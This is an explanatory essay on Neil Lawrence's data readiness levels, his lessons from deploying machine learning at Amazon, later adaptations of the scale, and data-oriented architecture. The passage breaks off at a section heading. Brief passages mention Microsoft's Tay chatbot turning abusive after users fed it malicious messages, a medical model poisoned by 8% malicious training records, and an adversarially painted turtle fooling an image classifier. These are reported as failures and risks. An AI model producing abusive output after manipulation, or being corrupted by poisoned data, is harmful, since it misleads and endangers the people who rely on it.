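# Neil Lawrence's data readiness levels and lessons from deploying machine learning at Amazon

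## What Lawrence learned from deploying machine learning at Amazon

Neil Lawrence is a machine learning researcher known partly for two ideas about data. Data readiness levels, which he proposed in 2017, are a scale of how close a data set is to being usable. Data-oriented architecture means building software around recorded streams of data, whereas most companies build it around programs that call one another. Both ideas respond to the same practical problem. A model that does well in the laboratory can go wrong once a business depends on it. Lawrence bases much of his case on his three years at Amazon.

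Before Amazon, Lawrence held a chair across the neuroscience and computer science departments at the University of Sheffield, according to *Neil Lawrence*, a profile by Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP). He was Director of Machine Learning at Amazon's Cambridge office from 2016 to 2019. Goddard (2019), who announced his move to the University of Cambridge that September, gives his time at Amazon as three years. He became the university's first DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning, a post that the AI company DeepMind helped to fund, and started on 1 October, according to the university's *Neil D. Lawrence* page. Since about 2015 he has also worked with Data Science Africa, a grassroots group that trains people in Africa and builds projects with farmers, clinics and ministries. His biography at ai@cam, the university's AI programme, traces his interest in deployment to that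 work, where a project normally has to cover everything from data collection to the final decision.

Lawrence sums up machine learning as data + model → prediction. The data are records of what has happened, such as past sales. The model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, plus assumptions, for instance that similar inputs should give similar outputs. A computer adjusts the numbers until the function fits the records, then uses the fitted function to predict new cases. The formula is useful mainly because it gives data the same importance as the model. In *Data Science and Digital Systems*, Lawrence (2019) complains that university courses spend almost no time on data. He suspects that people find data cleaning tedious. It is also hard to teach, because it requires knowledge of the models, the field the data come from and the damage bad data will do later.

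### The buying system

A large shop has to buy goods before customers order them. In *Deploying Machine Learning*, Lawrence (2020) sketches how an automated system might do this. Some models predict demand for each product and others predict supply. Other components use those predictions, along with storage costs, to set stock levels and place orders. The sketch is generic, and Lawrence does not claim that it is Amazon's actual design.

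Lawrence gives only an outline of the real system. In an undated lecture, *Intellectual Debt in the Agent Era*, he says that it makes purchases on weekly cycles, while managers meet weekly, monthly, quarterly and yearly to plan around it. Shortly before he left, Amazon moved its whole US network from two-day to one-day delivery, which meant changing how the entire buying system operated. He also calls the system "perhaps the world's largest AI", if one accepts that an AI is just an automated decision-making system and measures size by money automatically spent or goods automatically moved. He gives no figures for either measure. The claim is best taken as a reminder that much consequential AI has been routine software for ordering stock.

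Amazon's original website ran on one large program called Obidos. By the early 2000s that program was hard to maintain, and in 2006 the company finished replacing it with services. Each service does one job, and other components call it through a fixed interface (an API). Engineers call this design a service-oriented architecture. A small team, typically of four to ten people, owns each service and is responsible for its speed and availability.

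### Choosing what to predict

The machine learning models Lawrence worked with could not take over a whole job such as stocking a warehouse. Apart from exceptions such as those for speech and images, they turn a fixed list of numbers into an output. Somebody therefore has to divide the job into smaller tasks, which Lawrence calls decomposition or pigeonholing. Lawrence offers two tests for each task: whether it is repetitive, with well-defined inputs and output, and whether a mathematical function can represent it. Predicting how many kettles of a particular model customers in Leeds will order next week passes both tests, but deciding what to sell passes neither until someone breaks it down further.

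A team that divides a problem badly can end up with an accurate model of the wrong thing. Lawrence thinks teams pay too much attention to the type of model and too little to whether they chose the right sub-task, and he would leave routine model updates to automated tools so that managers never have to discuss them. *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (Paleyes, Urma and Lawrence, 2022), a survey of published deployments, includes the example of Booking.com. After the travel site deployed 150 models, it found that better model performance often did not improve the business, partly because measures such as clicks were a poor stand-in for completed bookings. Lawrence thinks Facebook had an easier time because its business depends so heavily on how users interact with the site. A company with more varied activities has to work harder to find the right sub-tasks.

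### Parts that adapt to one another

Once a job is split into components, the components start to depend on each other's mistakes. Lawrence's example is a driverless car in which one component detects the road surface and another uses that result to detect cyclists. If engineers improve the road detector by objective measures, the cyclist detector may get worse because it learned from the old detector's output, including its quirks.

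Suppose the old version always placed the edge of the road 20 centimetres too far to the left. A cyclist detector trained on that output would have learned to shift everything 20 centimetres to the right. When the team corrects the road edge, that shift becomes an error, so they have to retrain the cyclist detector, and then perhaps whatever depends on it.

In ordinary software, a team can safely rewrite the inside of a service as long as it keeps to the interface. The interface of a learned component fixes the format of its output, but its errors can still change, and neighbouring components have come to rely on those errors too. Paleyes and colleagues describe work by Bansal and colleagues in which a person used the model's output. An update that made the model more accurate could make the person and the model together perform worse, because the person had learned when to trust the old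 version.

An alternative to building separate components is to train the whole chain together. Lawrence accepts that this can improve performance, but objects that the result is harder to take apart, explain and adapt when circumstances change. Not all published cases support separation, however. Pinterest had been maintaining three sets of image embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise a picture) for three models. When its engineers merged the three sets into one, maintenance became simpler and performance on the individual tasks improved.

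### Models that go stale

A trained model reflects the period its data came from. In a February 2020 talk, *Intellectual Debt and the Death of the Programmer*, Lawrence compares this to a sell-by date. The technical name is drift, which Paleyes and colleagues define as a change in the joint distribution p(X, y), where X is the model's input and y the outcome it predicts. Since p(X, y) = p(X) · p(y | X), either factor can change. The mix of customers may change, or the same customers may start to behave differently. Covid-19 presumably caused both at Amazon, which by Lawrence's account had to radically change the range of products it bought.

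It is more awkward when a model spoils its own data. Suppose a buying system predicts that a toy will sell badly and orders none. Nobody can buy the toy, so the next version of the model trains on records of zero sales that seem to confirm the forecast. Lawrence argues that a model deployed at large scale can go stale very quickly this way. An extreme example from the survey is Tay, Microsoft's Twitter bot, which trained on its conversations with the public. Users flooded it with malicious messages, and Microsoft took it down after a troubling share of its own posts became abusive or offensive within 16 hours of its release.

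A stale model keeps running and returns predictions in the right format and at the right speed, so the usual checks on a service don't detect its decline. Lawrence says teams often leave out the monitoring that would catch it because they are under pressure to deploy. His remedy is progression testing, which uses repeated statistical checks to confirm that a live model still works as the world changes.

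### Data as code from a stranger

Lawrence imagines an engineer who finds a USB stick on the ground. She somehow knows that it contains one function that would help greatly with a business problem, and that it may also contain malicious code. The safest course is to leave it alone, but her manager tells her to use it. She would have to work as if she were debugging, reading the code piece by piece and writing down what she found and how she found it. At the end she might extract a single call to one function, having thought harder about that line than any other she had written. Even then, she would want the production system to monitor it.

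Lawrence thinks engineers should treat data from another team in the same way. The other team collected them for its own purposes, and in the worst case somebody has tampered with them. New data also keep arriving, as if the code on the stick were changing while the system runs. The comparison is close because data in machine learning determine what the machine does, as code does, whereas secure computing relies on keeping code and data apart. The survey cites a medical example in which malicious records equal to 8% of the training set were enough to make a simple model recommend the wrong dose for half of the patients.

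Few companies take anything like this care, and Lawrence calls the result the data crisis, after the "software crisis" of the late 1960s. In his 1972 Turing Award lecture, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra blamed the software crisis on increasingly powerful machines, which had turned programming from a mild problem into a gigantic one. Lawrence blames the data crisis on how interconnected machines have become. Data is easy to get but often poor in quality, and each team cleans the same data again because managers give no credit for cleaning that others could reuse.

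Programmers overcame the software crisis gradually, through better habits such as code review, better styles of programming and better tools such as version control, rather than through any single invention. Lawrence expects problems with data to be solved in the same way, and he asks for three changes. Organisations should treat data as the product and software as the means of making it. They need a shared language for data quality, which his readiness levels are meant to provide. They should also recognise data preparation as a separate job, since its daily problems differ from those of a software engineer or an applied scientist. He wants teams to clean data where they produce it, so that many others can use it without cleaning it again.

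The parallel with software seems sound for duplicated effort, since the team that produces a data set can remove duplicate records and mark missing values once for everybody. The parallel is weaker on what counts as finished, because that team cannot say whether the data suit a question that another team will think of next year. Some of the work will therefore always fall to the user.

### Nobody in charge of the whole

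Fred Brooks argued in his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month* that adding people to a late project makes it later, because everyone has to spend time bringing the newcomers up to speed. Companies reduce that time through separation of concerns, which means dividing a large system into parts that separate small teams can build and maintain. As a side effect, Lawrence says in another undated talk, *Auto AI and Machine Learning Systems Design*, no team is concerned with the overall operation of the system.

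Other kinds of engineering have the same division of labour but suffer less from it. A manager can look at a half-built bridge and see how far along it is. Senior Amazon staff walk the warehouse floor looking for problems, a practice manufacturers call a gemba walk. Software can't be inspected this way. Instead, there is often one long-serving engineer who more or less remembers how everything fits together. Lawrence nicknames this engineer Lancelot. Colleagues learn that changes fail unless Lancelot approves them, so he becomes a bottleneck, and eventually he loses track too.

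Reuse makes this worse, because once a service is available, any other team can call it for purposes its builders never considered. Lawrence gives the example of a bank that forecasts a customer's income and spending and feeds both into a loan decision. EU law forbids the bank from using characteristics such as race or religion, even indirectly, and gives the customer rights to an explanation. Even if each team can explain its own forecast, nobody at the bank may be able to explain the decision. Lawrence says that, for the same reason, testing each model for fairness does not guarantee that the combined system is fair.

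### Technical debt, intellectual debt and the dispute with Zittrain

Lawrence distinguishes technical debt from intellectual debt. Technical debt is the later work of maintaining a system built in haste. Intellectual debt is a term from the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, who defines it in *Intellectual Debt* (2022) as what accrues when people find out what works before they know why. His example is aspirin, which chemists discovered in 1897, though an explanation of how it works didn't follow until 1995. He thinks machine learning is spreading this approach from drug discovery to almost everything.

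Lawrence took up Zittrain's term "intellectual debt" in early 2020. As Lawrence reads him, Zittrain traces the debt to single models that nobody can interpret. But Lawrence thinks statisticians can already deal with a single model if they know what it is for. They can approximate it by a straight line near its usual inputs, change one input and see whether the output moves, or assemble test cases for accuracy or fairness. Teams that skip this work are neglecting maintenance, which is technical debt. For Lawrence, the lasting problem is the interaction of many components whose original purposes people have forgotten.

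The two are closer than this suggests, at least judging by Zittrain's 2022 chapter. Interacting systems are the second of the three worries he lists there, and his example is better than any of Lawrence's. In 2011 a used biology book was on sale on Amazon for over $1.7 million. One seller's program set its price at 99.83% of a rival's, and the rival's program set its price at 127.059% of the first seller's. Each round of repricing therefore raised both prices by about 27%, though either rule would look sensible if tested on its own.

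Where Lawrence and Zittrain disagree, Zittrain's view fits large language models better. All of Lawrence's tests depend on the tester knowing the context. That is reasonable for a demand forecasting model, because its inputs are a known list and its output has one use. A language model accepts any text, and its users decide what the task is. It therefore has no usual operating point to approximate around, and a set of test cases covers only the uses that somebody thought of. Testers have missed failures in narrower models too. Zittrain describes students at MIT who painted a 3D-printed turtle so that Google's image classifier labelled it a rifle from every angle.

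Lawrence could reply that a company using a language model for one job, such as sorting complaints, knows its context again and can test for that job. That seems right, and it defends much of his position. But a developer who trains the model for everyone doesn't know the context and can't test for it, much like a team whose service strangers have repurposed. Lawrence sounded less sure in a 2023 lecture recorded by the University of Oxford. He said that aircraft engineers had worked out how a plane should respond to ten pounds of pressure on the stick, and that nobody has anything comparable for machines that talk.

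### How far the evidence goes

Lawrence's Amazon lessons come from talks and essays. He publishes no failure counts or costs, and he does not compare projects that followed his advice with projects that did not. The best-known figure in the argument, 80%, is also weak evidence. He says in one paper that most data scientists report spending 80% of their time acquiring and cleaning data, and elsewhere in it that 80% of the resources for a machine learning problem need to go to data and perhaps 20% to the model. These are different claims, and he labels both anecdotal.

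The survey by Paleyes and colleagues comes closest to a systematic check. They read case studies of single projects, reviews of particular industries and "lessons learned" papers, nearly all from the previous five years, and did no interviews of their own. They found problems at all four stages of deployment, which they listed as managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Concerns about ethics, law, users' trust and security arose at every stage. At the data stage, for example, the developers of Firebird, a system that helps the Atlanta Fire Department choose which buildings to inspect, had to combine 12 data sets, including records of past fires, business licences and households. They matched the records by building address, but the addresses came in different formats and spellings, and correcting them took a great deal of time.

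The problems on Lawrence's list also occur well outside Amazon, but it is unclear whether they are the main reason that deployments fail. The survey does not rank its problems, because their severity depends on the business and the team. Lawrence co-wrote the survey, which notes that companies publish few such reports. Some of its cases involved other problems. Airbnb's search team failed several times to deploy a complex neural network and succeeded with a very small one, so the problem there was the model. Most doctors in a study in rural China could not use a diagnostic tool productively, largely because its interface did not suit their screens and other software. By contrast, data scientists at Microsoft named data issues as their main reason for doubting the quality of their work.

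One of Lawrence's broader claims is now out of date. In the undated lecture, he said that the systems of the time worked well only when their tasks were "pigeonholed, bounded in their scope". By late 2026 general-purpose agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, without anyone first reducing those tasks to a fixed list of inputs. Narrowing the task still looks like a good way to make results dependable, though. An agent that succeeded six times in ten would be useful to a programmer who checks its work, but too unreliable for a system that places orders unattended.

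His point about productivity is harder to judge. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and Lawrence wrote in 2019 that the same was true of AI. He expected new companies to benefit early and existing ones slowly, because existing companies have to fit the technology around systems they already run. That year the research firm IDC surveyed 2,473 organisations about their AI projects and found that a significant portion of the attempted deployments had failed, mainly because of lack of expertise, bias in the data and high costs. These findings, which Paleyes and colleagues cite, are consistent with slow adoption, with data as one of several causes. But a count of failed projects does not measure productivity, and a 2019 survey cannot show whether existing businesses have caught up since.

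## The data readiness scale and how it has been used

Lawrence (2017) begins his case for a shared language in *Data Readiness Levels* by arguing that people reason badly about things they have no words for and give vivid information more weight than abstract information. Data is abstract to most people, so a manager who hears that the company has plenty of it will budget for statisticians to analyse it, but may budget nothing for finding it, getting permission to use it and checking it.

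NASA faced a similar problem with new technology and developed technology readiness levels, which rate how close an invention is to working in the field. In the nine-level version that the US Department of Defense uses, level 1 means that researchers have reported the basic principles, and level 9 means that the finished system has worked on real missions. Having to write down a number makes a manager think about the work that remains. Lawrence wanted managers to do the same for data by asking what level it will have reached by, say, March and who will get it there.

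### One data set from C4 to A1

Suppose a retailer wants to predict how late its suppliers will deliver. Somebody in a planning meeting remarks that the warehouses must keep a record of arrivals. The data are at C4, which Lawrence calls hearsay data. The team has to find out whether the records exist and whether they are in a database, PDF files or a handwritten log book. It also has to find out who may lawfully see them and whether they are spread over many machines. Most of Band C is work for software engineers, with help from legal and ethics experts. The data reach C1 when an analyst can load them into analysis software and the team has settled the legal and ethical questions.

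In Band B the analyst checks whether the records contain what people believe they contain. The "arrival date" might be the day a clerk typed in the delivery. Some warehouses might leave the field blank when a lorry fails to come, while others enter a zero. The analyst also looks for wrong units, typing errors and biased collection, such as a warehouse that logs only the deliveries it complains about. Spreadsheets need extra care, because a user may have sorted one column without the others, and spreadsheet software sometimes turns gene names into dates.

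This is a data scientist's job, and much of it is plotting the data before testing any hypothesis. Lawrence wants managers to see the plots too, so that they learn the limits of their data. Data at B1 can still have faults, as long as the analyst has a broad idea of what they are. He thinks getting data to B1 is often the most expensive part of a project.

The task is considered only at Band A. To predict lateness, the retailer needs the promised delivery dates as well as the actual ones. If nobody kept them, it has to start collecting them or pay someone to recover them from old emails. Other projects need experts to label examples by hand. At this stage the team needs statisticians and machine learning scientists, who can work out what information the question requires and how the data might be biased. Once they have compared the data with the task and fixed what they can, the data are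 at A1.

Separating the bands helps with hiring. One of Lawrence's imagined conversations is about a project that failed because it hired too many statisticians and then had them get the data to C1, a job for software engineers. In another, a manager accepts a $100,000 bill for reaching B1 because four further studies need the same data.

### Why a level can fall

The retailer's records may be at A1 for predicting lateness but only at B1 for predicting which goods arrive damaged, if nobody wrote down the damage. In an earlier blog post, also called *Data Readiness Levels*, Lawrence says that many data sets would revert to B1 whenever their context changed, even if people had refined them to A1 many times before. *Data Readiness for Natural Language Processing* (Olsson and Sahlgren, 2020) gives the example of clean, unlabelled text on general subjects, which can be at Band A for pre-training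 a language model but is only at Band B for training a program to pick out names, because that task needs text from the right field with the names already marked.

Projects can therefore share the work of Bands C and B, but not Band A. Academic researchers easily overlook the earlier bands. Lawrence pointed out in 2019 that many of them only handle data at the top grade, because they use benchmarks or collected the data with a question in mind.

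Combining two data sets also sends a team back down the scale. Medical records without names and a list of residents with their birth dates and postcodes may each be safe to hold, but joining them could identify patients. The team therefore has to reopen the ethical questions of Band C. It then has to repeat Band B, because the two sources may have collected their data differently. For example, one hospital might date a case by the test and another by the result. It would therefore be a mistake to give the combined data the lower of the two original levels.

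### Two case studies

Lawrence's first case is his own attempt to tidy the archive of the *Proceedings of Machine Learning Research*, a series that publishes conference papers. The archive held 3,198 papers, all electronic, with no privacy or ownership problems. He planned to load the titles and abstracts into Python in his spare time over a weekend, but reaching C1 took about six working days.

The obstacles were small. Authors had pasted abstracts from PDFs, in which typesetting software joins letters such as "f" and "i" into a single character that Lawrence's program could not read. Typesetting commands and accented names caused more errors. The six days slightly overstate the data work, since part of the time went on a new website. Lawrence had already thought of the readiness levels when he started, but he admits that he still underestimated the job and then rushed it. The case is good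 evidence that people misjudge this kind of work, but it gives little reason to think that knowing the scale prevents the mistake.

In the second case, which had larger consequences, Lawrence worked with Makerere University in Kampala and UN Global Pulse, a United Nations data group, on predicting disease in Uganda. The team wanted to know how malaria in one district was related to malaria in others, and to rainfall, altitude and vegetation. Two doctoral students, Martin Mubangizi and Ricardo Andrade-Pacheco, did much of the work. Collating the data probably took 70–80% of the effort. They had to interpret satellite images and align maps, and whenever the government split a district in two, they had to divide its historical data too.

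For privacy reasons the university could see only regional totals of malaria cases. Andrade-Pacheco finished his thesis without finding any spatial correlation among the districts. He then spent three months at UN Global Pulse, which had permission to see the returns from individual health centres. There he and Mubangizi discovered that whoever produced the totals had not allowed for missing returns. When they changed the model to deal with missing values, the expected correlation appeared.

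An invented example shows how this can happen. Two neighbouring districts have four health centres each, and every centre treats 100 malaria cases in May. In June malaria rises by 20% everywhere, so every centre treats 120.

| | May total | June total | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| East: all four centres report | 400 | 480 | +20% |
| West: one centre sends no return | 400 | 360 | −10% |

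Malaria rose equally in the west and in the neighbouring area, but it appears to fall in the west because one of the four centres there has a missing form. Enough gaps of this kind can hide a real correlation. An analyst with the separate returns can see that the other three centres reported 120 cases each, and can estimate the fourth if it had a fairly typical month. With only the total of 360, the analyst cannot tell whether a form is missing or cases really fell.

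Lawrence believes the readiness levels would have led the team to question how the health system had prepared its totals. They might have, but he also says that the people supplying the data may not have known the answer, and that nothing could replace looking at the data directly. Permission to see the raw records, which is a Band C issue, solved the problem. The totals had passed Band C in the sense that they loaded into software, but they were too coarse for anyone to complete Band B.

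### How well defined the scale is

Lawrence describes C4, C1, B1 and A1, and leaves the levels between them blank. He gives no scoring rule, so two analysts could reasonably label the same data differently. His evidence is the two cases above, which he calls anecdotal. He presented the scale as a rough start, thought fine distinctions would be premature, and said it would need consensus before organisations could use it.

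US agencies working on nanotechnology had already published a more finely divided scale in 2013, in the NKI Signature Initiative's *Data Readiness Levels Discussion Document*. Its seven levels, from 0 to 6, describe the quality and maturity of data from experiments and model predictions. Lawrence rejected it as too specific to its field, with "an obsession with units". Unlike his scale, however, it includes metadata at each level that help other people to assess, reproduce or use the data. Lawrence says that analysts must pass on the decisions they made in Bands C and B, but a label such as B1 cannot record them. Afzal and colleagues (2020), in *Data Readiness Report*, proposed a document for this purpose, to accompany a data set and list its quality problems and every change people have made to it. If such a document had noted the missing returns, the Ugandan team might have avoided its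 false result.

Guan, Gentimis and colleagues (2017), in *First Study on Data Readiness Level*, tried to replace judgement with a computed score. They measure how ready a set of documents D is to answer a question q. A topic model first turns each document d, and the question itself, into a list of proportions g, for example 70% floods and 30% football. Relevance is then the average similarity between the documents and the question:

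Relevance(D, q) = (1/N) · Σ [g(d) · g(q)] / [‖g(d)‖ ‖g(q)‖]

Here N is the number of documents. If the question is entirely about floods, a document entirely about floods scores 1, one split evenly between floods and football scores about 0.71, and one entirely about football scores 0. A separate coherence score is higher when the documents are more similar to one another in topic.

The score is repeatable and, like A1, depends on the question. But a false rumour about a flood can score as highly as an accurate report. Guan and colleagues also list believability and noisiness as parts of readiness, but their two proposed measures cover only relevance and coherence. The measures therefore automate part of Band A for data that is already accessible, and omit the checks on faithfulness that went wrong in Uganda.

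### What later users added

Olsson and Sahlgren, who built language software for Swedish companies and public bodies, turned the bands into questions for project teams to discuss. *We Need to Talk About Data* (Olsson and Sahlgren, 2021) lists fifteen, with five on Band C, two on Band B and eight on Band A. Everyone involved in a project agrees on an answer of "yes", "partially", "no" or "don't know" to each. "Don't know" counts as worse than "no", which is sensible because a team can plan around a known gap. The project manager plots the answers on a radar chart, a circle with one spoke per question, and the group tries to enlarge the enclosed area over time.

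The obstacles in their nine examples vary widely. One client's supposedly public data turned out to be a licensed news feed. In another organisation, staff held back data that management had told them to release, which Olsson and Sahlgren connect with fear for jobs. A third project had excellent text but no plan for labelling it. The chart is a weaker tool than the conversation. Its area changes with the order of the questions, and a "no" on lawful access, which can stop a project, counts no more than a "no" on sharing the results. Olsson and Sahlgren found the method very useful in several projects, but they did not compare those projects with others that didn't use it.

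Olsson and Sahlgren also report fairly few problems with Band B, where Lawrence expected the greatest expense. The difference may be due partly to the kind of data and partly to the definitions. Even people who used Lawrence's bands had not reached the consensus he asked for. His Band B concerns whether data match their description, whatever the task, whereas Olsson and Sahlgren require data leaving Band B to be representative of the task at hand.

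In *Exploratory Visual Analysis for Increasing Data Readiness in Artificial Intelligence Projects* (2024), Tiger, Jakobsson and colleagues found the original levels "purposefully vague" and added more precise questions and charts for answering them. For Band B, they ask whether the data changed during collection. For Band A, they replace the broad question of whether the data can solve the task with seven narrower ones, including whether the inputs carry information about the outcome and how large the errors are. Some of these questions concern the model as much as the data, so their Band A covers more than Lawrence's.

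One of their projects tried to predict how long an incident would disrupt train traffic. It started with about two million log entries describing some 50,000 incidents, about 36,000 of which remained at Band A. A chart of incidents over time showed very few in the early records, and the railway staff explained that reporting routines had changed in late 2015. The team also put substantial effort into taking weather data through Bands C and B, because everyone expected weather to matter. It made no significant difference to the results, since extreme weather was too rare to affect the average error. Written descriptions of the incidents were also disappointing, and the team thinks it could have saved several days by stopping when a plot first showed little connection with the length of the delay. A team that follows the bands in order can complete the work for Bands C and B before it learns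 that the data are not useful.

Castelijns, Maas and Vanschoren published a stricter version of the scale in 2020. As Tiger and colleagues describe it, its five bands run from C to AAA, but even AAA data have no target task, so the top of that scale corresponds only to Lawrence's Band B. *How to Data in Datathons* (Mougan, Bazzi and colleagues, 2023) instead replaces the single label with separate ratings for readiness, relevance, bias, sensitivity and quantity, each on four levels. It draws on more than 80 short data science events at the Alan Turing Institute. Clean, well-documented weather records would score highly on readiness but very low on relevance if the task was to predict what shoppers will buy.

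The best-known public use of the bands came during the Covid-19 pandemic, when DELVE, a group the Royal Society set up to give policy advice, assigned a band to each data source it looked for. The DELVE Initiative's *Data Readiness* (2020) adds a Band D for data that do not exist. It also makes the band depend on who wants to use the data, so the same records can be in Band A for their owner and Band C for a researcher without clearance.

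DELVE wanted data on people's movements from mobile phones and on spending from bank cards. In Britain both stayed in Band C from the start of the pandemic until the report came out in November 2020. Spain published daily movements between more than 3,000 districts, based on over 80% of the country's phones. Its statistics office had already negotiated with the three main operators for a commuting study, and that groundwork had taken more than a year. DELVE could use the bands to see where it was stuck, but Britain lacked the agreements needed to obtain the data. For this reason a companion paper by Lawrence, Montgomery and Paquet (2020), *Organisational Data Maturity*, rates the organisations that hold data, on five levels from "reactive", where people share files ad hoc, to "transparent", where outsiders can use the data under agreed safeguards.

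The DELVE Initiative also suggested an easy way to avoid wasted effort like the Swedish railway team's. Data owners could publish a description of their data and a dummy version with a few made-up rows. Researchers could then rule out some unsuitable data sets before spending months on getting access, although dummy rows would not have shown the railway team that weather had so little effect on delays.

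### "AI-ready data"

By 2025 and 2026, much of this discussion used the phrase "AI-ready data" instead. In *Data Readiness for Scientific AI at Scale*, Brewer and colleagues (2025) kept the name "data readiness levels" but defined five new levels: raw, cleaned, labelled, feature-engineered and fully AI-ready. These levels describe processing steps, which makes them easier to check than Lawrence's bands. They also suit one purpose, training large scientific models.

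Other groups prefer checklists. Weigel, Bumberger and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for AI-Ready Data in Earth and Environmental Science*, cite Lawrence and set out 25 criteria. They object that a single level can hide how much readiness depends on the task. Filling gaps in a series of temperature readings helps some models, but it spoils the data for a researcher developing a gap-filling method. Lawrence already made Band A depend on the task, so the objection applies most strongly to versions of the scale that treat Band B as a cleaning stage. If Band B only requires the analyst to know where the gaps are, as in the 2017 paper, the data remain usable for both purposes.

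The Open Data Institute, a London organisation that promotes data sharing, has a rival framework for publishers. In *An actionable framework for AI-ready data*, Majithia, Carey-Wilson and colleagues (2026) complain that earlier schemes assess data but give publishers no guidance on improving it. They compare eight frameworks, including Afzal's report and the Castelijns scale but not Lawrence's. His idea has spread, but his lettered levels have not become the standard.

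### Whether AI agents make Bands C and B cheaper

Much of the work in these bands is programming, which AI agents now do well. An agent could probably have written most of the conversion scripts for Lawrence's conference archive in much less than six days. *DeepPrep*, a system for preparing tables, suits such jobs because it applies a step, checks the resulting table and can revise earlier decisions. *DeepPrep* (2026) reports accuracy comparable to GPT-5 at one-fifteenth of the running cost, but this comparison between two AI systems doesn't measure how much staff time an organisation would save.

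In *Automated Data Readiness for Scientific AI*, Wilkinson, Anantharaj and colleagues (2026) criticise Lawrence's bands for naming the state of data without giving a way to improve it that a computer could carry out. They also warn that an agent preparing data without guidance may assume a file format without checking it or leave no record of what it did. It may also rescale the data using averages that include the test examples, which leaks information about the test into training. Their system, REDI, gives agents ready-made steps to call. In climate science, protein research, materials science and nuclear fusion, it produced data equivalent to the output of specialists' pipelines, with what they call significantly less manual effort.

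It is hard to judge how much effort agents save, partly because the effort needed without them is uncertain. Wilkinson and colleagues write that practitioners consistently report spending 70–80% of project effort on preparing data, citing Lawrence's 2017 paper, but that paper gives the figure only as his rough estimate for the Ugandan project. To measure the saving, teams would have to log their hours in each band, with and without agents.

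Tests of quality are also recent. In July 2026, Liang, Cai and colleagues wrote in *DataPrep-Bench* that no unified benchmark yet measured how well AI prepares training data from start to finish, and they introduced one. It judges prepared data by how useful the data are for training a model. That is a reasonable test of Band A, but it can miss errors in Band B. For example, if the Ugandan team had tested a model on more district totals from the same source, those totals could have contained the same gaps. *Can LLMs Clean Up Your Mess?* (2026), a survey of the field, still lists reliable agent workflows and robust evaluation among the open problems.

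Access may be the hardest problem to reduce, because an agent also needs permission to see the records. *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026) addresses part of this problem by using tasks from health and social surveys to test models that researchers can run on their own computers. Such models help a team that already holds sensitive data, but they would not have produced an agreement with Britain's phone companies or given the Ugandan students the health centres' returns.

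## How a data-oriented architecture works

Suppose an ordering service, B, requests a forecast of next week's kettle sales from a forecasting service, A. Before replying, A queries a promotions service, C, to check whether the shop is planning a discount. A returns 400, B orders 400 kettles, and customers buy 90. To find out what went wrong, an engineer needs B's request, C's reply and A's forecast. These were sent over the network, and Paleyes, Cabrera and Lawrence (2021) point out in *An Empirical Evaluation of Flow Based Programming* that nothing in a service-oriented architecture guarantees that they were stored.

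A team that wants to train a better forecasting model has the same difficulty. It needs many pairs (X, y) of inputs X that A received and outputs y that A returned. It also has to match each pair with the right reply from C, which gets harder with every service added. Some of the data will be in logs and databases, but the developers of each service decide what to keep and in what format. Paleyes and colleagues cite an account of this problem at Twitter, where services produced rich logs that were usually inconsistent, incomplete and hard to parse. Many data science projects stall while people are still looking for data.

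Confluent's *The Data Dichotomy* (2017), a talk from the company behind the streaming software Apache Kafka, traces the problem to two conflicting aims. Data management requires people to expose data, while services are designed to hide it. If no outside program reads a team's database, the team can replace it without warning anyone. But data scientists usually need that data, and the conflict gets worse as systems grow and share more data.

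### Streams instead of calls

In a data-oriented architecture, components communicate by reading and writing recorded data, usually in streams. For example, a promotions component writes each planned discount to a stream. A forecasting component reads that stream and a stream of past sales, then writes its forecasts to a third stream, which an ordering component reads. No component calls another, so each team only has to know about the streams its own component uses. Engineers call this data coupling and consider it the loosest way to connect two components.

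Recording the streams would not be enough if components also kept private notes. A forecasting component that held a running average in its own memory could give different forecasts on Tuesday and Wednesday from identical inputs, and the record would not show why. Lawrence therefore wants components to be stateless, meaning that anything they need to remember goes on a stream. For a machine learning model, this includes the parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts. They become a declared input alongside the ordinary input x:

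y = f(x, θ)

An engineer who has x, θ and the right version of the code f can reproduce the forecast, provided that the model uses no random numbers or the system recorded those too.

A service requests data when it is about to run a computation, which engineers call a pull update. In a streaming system, the arrival of a new record starts the computation, which is called a push update. *Auto AI and Machine Learning Systems Design* explains that streaming systems work on rows of data because the full column is never available. An average over all sales would never be final, so a program might average only the last seven days.

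Since every component declares what it reads and writes, software can draw the whole system as a graph. An engineer can trace the order for 400 kettles back through the graph to the forecast, the discount and the parameters. This reduces intellectual debt somewhat, because people no longer have to ask Lancelot which components contributed to a decision. But the graph doesn't show why a complicated model turned those inputs into 400.

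A company can build such a system on an ordinary SQL database, but Lawrence says it then has to do more work to record where data came from and save past versions.

### Principles and responsibilities

The idea of a data-oriented architecture is older than Lawrence's work on it. In 2017, for example, Vorhemus and Schikuta proposed one for real-time systems without central servers. Cabrera, Paleyes and colleagues drew on such work in *Real-world Machine Learning Systems* (2023) to set out three principles for machine learning.

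The first principle is to treat "data as a first-class citizen". Designers start with the data that components will share and treat the operations on them as secondary, and the shared data keep a history of the system's states. The second principle is to prioritise decentralisation. A component uses the data and computing power on its own device first, then those on nearby devices, and uses a central server only as a fallback. This can reduce delays and leave people in control of their own data. It also matters for the many organisations that can't afford much cloud computing. The third principle, openness, means that components can join the system without a central controller having to integrate them. They exchange messages in a common format, and each component controls which of its data it publishes.

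*Data-Oriented Architectures* (Cabrera, 2024) applies the principles to a Kenyan university's project to monitor the water level of the Ewaso Nyiro river. Sensors send readings to a gateway, which publishes them to a message broker. A listener subscribes to the readings and writes them to a database, where an anomaly detector and a web display can read them. Someone could add a flood forecast without changing the sensors. The project follows the first and third principles but relies on Google's cloud, which is expensive. Cabrera therefore suggests processing some data at the gateway and moving components closer to the river.

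In a service-oriented company, a team mainly has to prevent hard failures, such as crashes and overloads. Machine learning adds soft failures, such as a stale model or one that another team uses for an unsuitable purpose. In what Lawrence calls a data-first organisation, each team is therefore responsible for the quality of its output stream as well as the availability of its service. *Intellectual Debt in the Agent Era* counts fairness and explainability as part of that quality.

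His rule that teams should clean data at output, not at input, follows from this. Under this rule, whoever produced the district totals in the Ugandan malaria project would have been responsible for marking the missing returns. That person was much better placed to know about them than a student who received only the totals.

### A ride-hailing app in both designs

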